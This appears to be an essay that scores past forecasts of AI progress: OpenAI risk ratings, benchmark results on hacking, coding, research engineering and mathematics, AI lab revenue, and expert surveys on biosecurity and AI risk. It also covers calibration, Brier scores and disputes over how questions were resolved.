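The survey's organisers and Epoch AI give different starting levels for o1-preview. Binksmith and colleagues wrote that it was Low for CBRN and Medium for cybersecurity, while Epoch AI reverses the two. Epoch AI is right. OpenAI (2024) rated o1 Medium for persuasion and CBRN and Low for autonomy and cybersecurity in its system card, and described these ratings as identical to o1-preview's. The survey's question about whether a model would reach Medium in cybersecurity also implies a starting level below Medium.

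The four probabilities refer to different steps because the categories started at different levels. Somebody who gave 60% to cybersecurity and 30% to CBRN was forecasting a rise to Medium in the first and to High in the second, which does not imply that dangerous hacking would come before dangerous biology. High also had much greater consequences, because OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was Medium or below. Respondents gave less than even odds to the two steps that might hold up a release and more than even odds to the other two.

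OpenAI took the three steps in the order of the medians. It rated o3-mini Medium for autonomy while still rating it Low for cybersecurity. Deep research reached Medium for cybersecurity in a system card dated 25 February 2025, and in July ChatGPT agent became the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology. The autonomy and cybersecurity questions were settled within about five weeks of the survey's close, so they tested foresight only over a very short period.

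### A Brier score that depends on one decision

The three squared errors add up to 0.7725, so the medians' Brier score is 0.7725 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.26. Forecasting 50% each time would have scored 0.25.

Almost two thirds of the total error comes from the CBRN question. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues planned to mark it ambiguous and leave it unscored, because OpenAI had just replaced its CBRN category with one for biology and chemistry. In the final results, however, it counted as a yes. Without it, the score is (0.1225 + 0.16) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.14, which looks quite good. If the organisers had required proof of the ability and scored CBRN as a no, the average score across the three questions would be 0.12.

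The argument for resolving the question as yes is that OpenAI reported a High rating in the category that covers most of the old one. Epoch AI goes further and writes that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the bar for helping non-experts. OpenAI's first High ratings in biology don't show that a model met this bar, because they were precautions. Metaculus' copy of the question, *OpenAI flags high AI CBRN risk by 2025*, was still unresolved in July 2026, a year after OpenAI's announcement about ChatGPT agent, and its forecast stood at 10%.

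Epoch AI read the explanations that some respondents left. Many doubted that a model would meet either of the two criteria for a High rating. They thought it would struggle to develop a truly novel threat, and they didn't expect it to give meaningful help to people with basic training. Some probably overestimated OpenAI's reluctance to report a higher rating.

There was evidence on both sides while the survey was open. In the o1 card of December 2024, OpenAI wrote that its models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because this takes hands-on laboratory skills that the models could not replace. But in a test described in the same card, biologists with PhDs compared other experts' answers to long questions about biological threats with those of a version of o1 without its safety training. They preferred the model's answers for accuracy 75% of the time and for ease of execution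 80% of the time.

OpenAI treated a model as High less than eight months later, so the respondents were wrong about what OpenAI would announce. They may have been right about what novices could do, because the laboratory trial suggests that hands-on skill was still an obstacle for them in mid-2025.

### Faster hacking, slower coding

The test scores are easier to judge, because OpenAI's caution doesn't enter into them.

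| Test | What it covers | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Professional-level hacking challenges | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench | AI research engineering | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

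Hacking improved much more than respondents expected and coding somewhat less. The comparison with *AI 2027* showed a similar pattern.

Part of the forecasting error on Cybench came from a starting score that was too low. The organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured o1 at 45%. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, which would have given a forecast of 72% from the correct starting score and halved the error.

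The other half has more to do with how people reasoned. According to Epoch AI, many respondents did not extrapolate the existing trend and just thought the challenges were hard. Many also expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, since these would bring more scrutiny. Anthropic nevertheless published a high score for Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 challenges that the company had set up from the original 40.

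The forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, was 88%, which was seven points too high. Respondents reasonably noted that companies trained their models specifically to do well on it, and that scores tend to rise quickly once they start to climb.

The RE-Bench forecast was almost exactly right, although the score of 1.13 is Gemini 3 Pro's on only five of the seven tasks, and newer models might have scored higher had they been tested. Among the human experts, the median score was 0.66 after eight hours and the 90th percentile was 1.22, so by the end of 2025 AI was close to the best human research engineers on these tasks. Epoch AI cautions, much as the *AI 2027* forecasters had, that the tasks are far tidier than real AI research. Predicting a RE-Bench score correctly is therefore weak evidence that someone can predict when AI will automate research.

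The median of all forecasts for FrontierMath was within a point of the result, but only by luck. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and o3's score of 24% was already above the median forecast of people who had answered before the announcement. Their median was about 30 points too low, while the median of people who answered afterwards was about 10 points too high.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* ranks three of the project's own staff among 413 participants: Jonas Vollmer 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Compared with other respondents, they did particularly well on the hacking benchmark Cybench, where they expected faster progress. Larsen and Kokotajlo did worst on the research engineering benchmark RE-Bench, where they also expected faster progress but it did not occur.

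Lifland helped to run the survey, chose the scoring method and made the decisions about results, so he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard. Other organisations published the test scores, which gave him no obvious way to favour his colleagues on those questions, but he had more room for judgement on the CBRN question.

### Ajeya Cotra's answers

Cotra, who came third, submitted her forecasts on 13 December 2024, a week before OpenAI announced o3. In January 2026 she scored them on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

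She overestimated progress on nearly every test except FrontierMath. She thought she did "fine" on OpenAI's risk ratings. Her largest error was on revenue. She expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach about $17 billion, but it reached about $30.5 billion.

Cotra noted that this is the opposite of the usual complaint, that AI forecasters underestimate test scores and overestimate real-world use. The median respondent made a similar mistake about revenue, forecasting $16 billion. The organisers had supplied a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and a better figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling the better figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

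Her high rank doesn't mean she is right about the order of capabilities, because a respondent could rank near the top by being slightly less wrong than others about revenue and mathematics, without any special insight into hacking or biology.

### Hundreds of answers to eleven questions

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time. Testing this requires many events, and surveying more people doesn't make up for having too few.

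The risk ratings supply three resolved questions. If the median probabilities were exactly right and the outcomes independent, all three would resolve yes 0.65 × 0.60 × 0.30 ≈ 12% of the time, which is unusual but not very surprising. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has an expected squared error of p × (1 − p) on a question with true probability p. Over these three questions that averages 0.23, with a standard deviation of about 0.08, so the actual average of 0.26 is well within the expected range. The same results would be even less surprising if the true chances had all been 80% or 90%, in which case the respondents were badly underconfident. Three events are too few to tell whether the respondents were well calibrated or underconfident.

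If a well-calibrated forecaster instead gave each of 24 independent events a 60% chance, the share that happened would have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points around 60%. It would take about that many events to begin to distinguish this forecaster from one whose "60%" events happen 80% of the time. OpenAI's ratings, like the threshold dates on prediction platforms, are far from independent.

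Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Epoch AI counted 906 valid ranges across the five tests, revenue and public concern, and about 77% of them contained the result, close to the intended 80%. The share was 87% for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. Because the 906 ranges cover only seven outcomes, a single different result on Cybench could have turned dozens of hits into misses, or the reverse.

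Survey respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted test scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. The group with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The AI Futures Project observed that accurate forecasts of test scores would "naively" put the world on track for human-level AI in 2030, the respondents' median date. The two groups' similar accuracy undercuts even that cautious inference.

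### Biology specialists and a test that models passed early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Its results weaken one possible explanation for why the AI Digest's respondents missed the CBRN result, which is that few of them knew much biology.

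The institute recruited the experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, a biotechnology research consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Of the 46 experts, 59% claimed expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. They are a much more relevant group than followers of an AI newsletter, although people who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity may be more worried than other biologists.

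Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. Participants then estimated it again under thirteen assumptions about what AI could do by early 2026. The median expert estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

Participants also estimated when AI would reach these levels. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full study, reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to match the top virology team until after 2030. The researchers then tested existing models and found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so in April 2025, more than five years earlier than the median forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks that models have probably also reached another of the thirteen levels, strong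 answers to long questions about making biological threats. The expert comparisons in the o1 system card also suggest this.

The experts gave the 1.5% figure when they believed the test was years out of reach, so it should not be taken as the annual risk now. To imagine AI passing the test by early 2026, they may have had to imagine much faster progress in everything else. When a model passes a test that was thought to be distant, the danger may be closer than people thought, or the test may have been a poor sign of danger. The trial with novices supports the second explanation, at least for models of that period.

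The experts' answers give some reason to doubt their estimates. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% in a scenario where AI enables half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza. That is slightly below the figure for the virology test, although the influenza scenario would demonstrate danger far more directly than a written test. With 46 experts, the difference may be noise, but it suggests that the answers express a general level of alarm more than a calculation about each step of an attack.

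Both groups expected biological milestones later than they came. The first milestone was a company's precaution and the second was a written test, both of which fall short of the feared ability. In the influenza scenario, the experts' median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if companies kept their models' weights private and protected the models against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and if governments required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

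### The expert panel of 2026

Since the summer of 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters and a large sample of the public, usually monthly. The experts are mainly computer scientists, AI industry staff, economists and policy researchers. They are more senior than the AI Digest's volunteers, but few were chosen for their knowledge of hacking or pathogens.

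Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the panel's late-2025 questions on automated research as a way to study whether AI could set off an explosion in its own abilities. Most of the questions used indirect measures, such as company valuations, data centres and the hiring of junior staff. The most direct was about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming. The median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

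The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A commenter on its post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, and that GPT-5.2 had solved 5 and earlier models had together already solved 3 of them. Five successes in 15 are compatible with a true success rate of about 15% to 58%. Even so, the median expert probably was underestimating progress, because the institute had found the same error on three older tests.

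Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts of METR's time horizons. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Three days before the survey closed, METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview raised it to just over three hours.

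The same experts' longer forecast, 80% success on eight-hour tasks by 2030, implies a sharp slowdown. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes only 1.2 more doublings, and if that happened in mid-2030, each doubling would take nearly three years. The superforecasters' date of 2028 implies a milder slowdown. These medians come from separate questions, so perhaps no single expert held both views. Dependable success on OpenAI's own research tasks barely improved in 2026, which offers some support for pessimism about reliability. But the question was about METR's tests, which have not yet shown a doubling time anywhere near three years.

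### Which harms the panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) comes closer to forecasting the order in which dangers arrive. In May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying each of these by 62% gives an overall chance of roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

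Respondents most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Fewer expected it to come from transport accidents or from people deliberately using AI as a weapon. The high ranking of cyberattacks is consistent with Scott Alexander's prediction that hacking would frighten people before bioterrorism. But the ranking only measures how often respondents mentioned each cause, so a cause they mentioned less often could still come first.

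The panel expected cybercrime losses to grow more slowly than they have recently, even if AI progress is rapid. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. For 2031, the median expert expected $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The rapid case implies growth of about 22% a year. If losses kept growing at 27% a year, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031, close to the $93 billion that experts gave a one-in-four chance of reaching or exceeding in the rapid case. Many respondents expected deepfakes and personalised fraud to drive the losses. A model could make fraud much cheaper without being able to break into a hardened system, so this forecast is weak evidence about when models will reach OpenAI's High or Critical thresholds.

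The institute's scenario for rapid progress also combines abilities that must be separated to forecast their order. It describes AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work, so coding, research and laboratory biology would all have arrived by then.

A question's wording also affects which events count towards a forecast. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not count because the question covered only first public releases, and Anthropic had already released both systems.

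### Forecasts for the end of 2026

AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. The AI Futures Project's announcement of the survey listed test scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion as topics, but did not mention developers' risk ratings. Omitting the ratings avoids another dispute like the one over CBRN, but it also leaves the risk thresholds out of the survey.

One of its questions is how fast METR's time horizons will have doubled by the end of 2026. In March, traders on the matching Manifold market, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, put the median doubling time at just under four months. They gave an 18% chance to less than three months and a 5% chance to more than seven. The traders expected much faster progress than LEAP's experts did a month or two later, though they bet play money and answered a different question.

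Cotra's 2026 forecasts come closer to giving an order. On Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. She gave a 5% chance that AI would beat the world's best expert in every field by then, including the best virologist at inventing dangerous viruses. She thought the main route to such a system was automated AI research followed by very fast progress within the same year.

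Cotra expects research automation to arrive before the most extreme biological ability. Her forecast doesn't cover lower levels of biological ability, where a model helps experts instead of surpassing all of them. As far as anyone outside the companies knew, neither event had happened by late November 2026. If neither happens by the end of the year, her Brier score will be (0.01 + 0.0025) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.006. A forecaster who gave each event a 1% chance would score better, but neither score would show whether research automation or the biological ability comes first.
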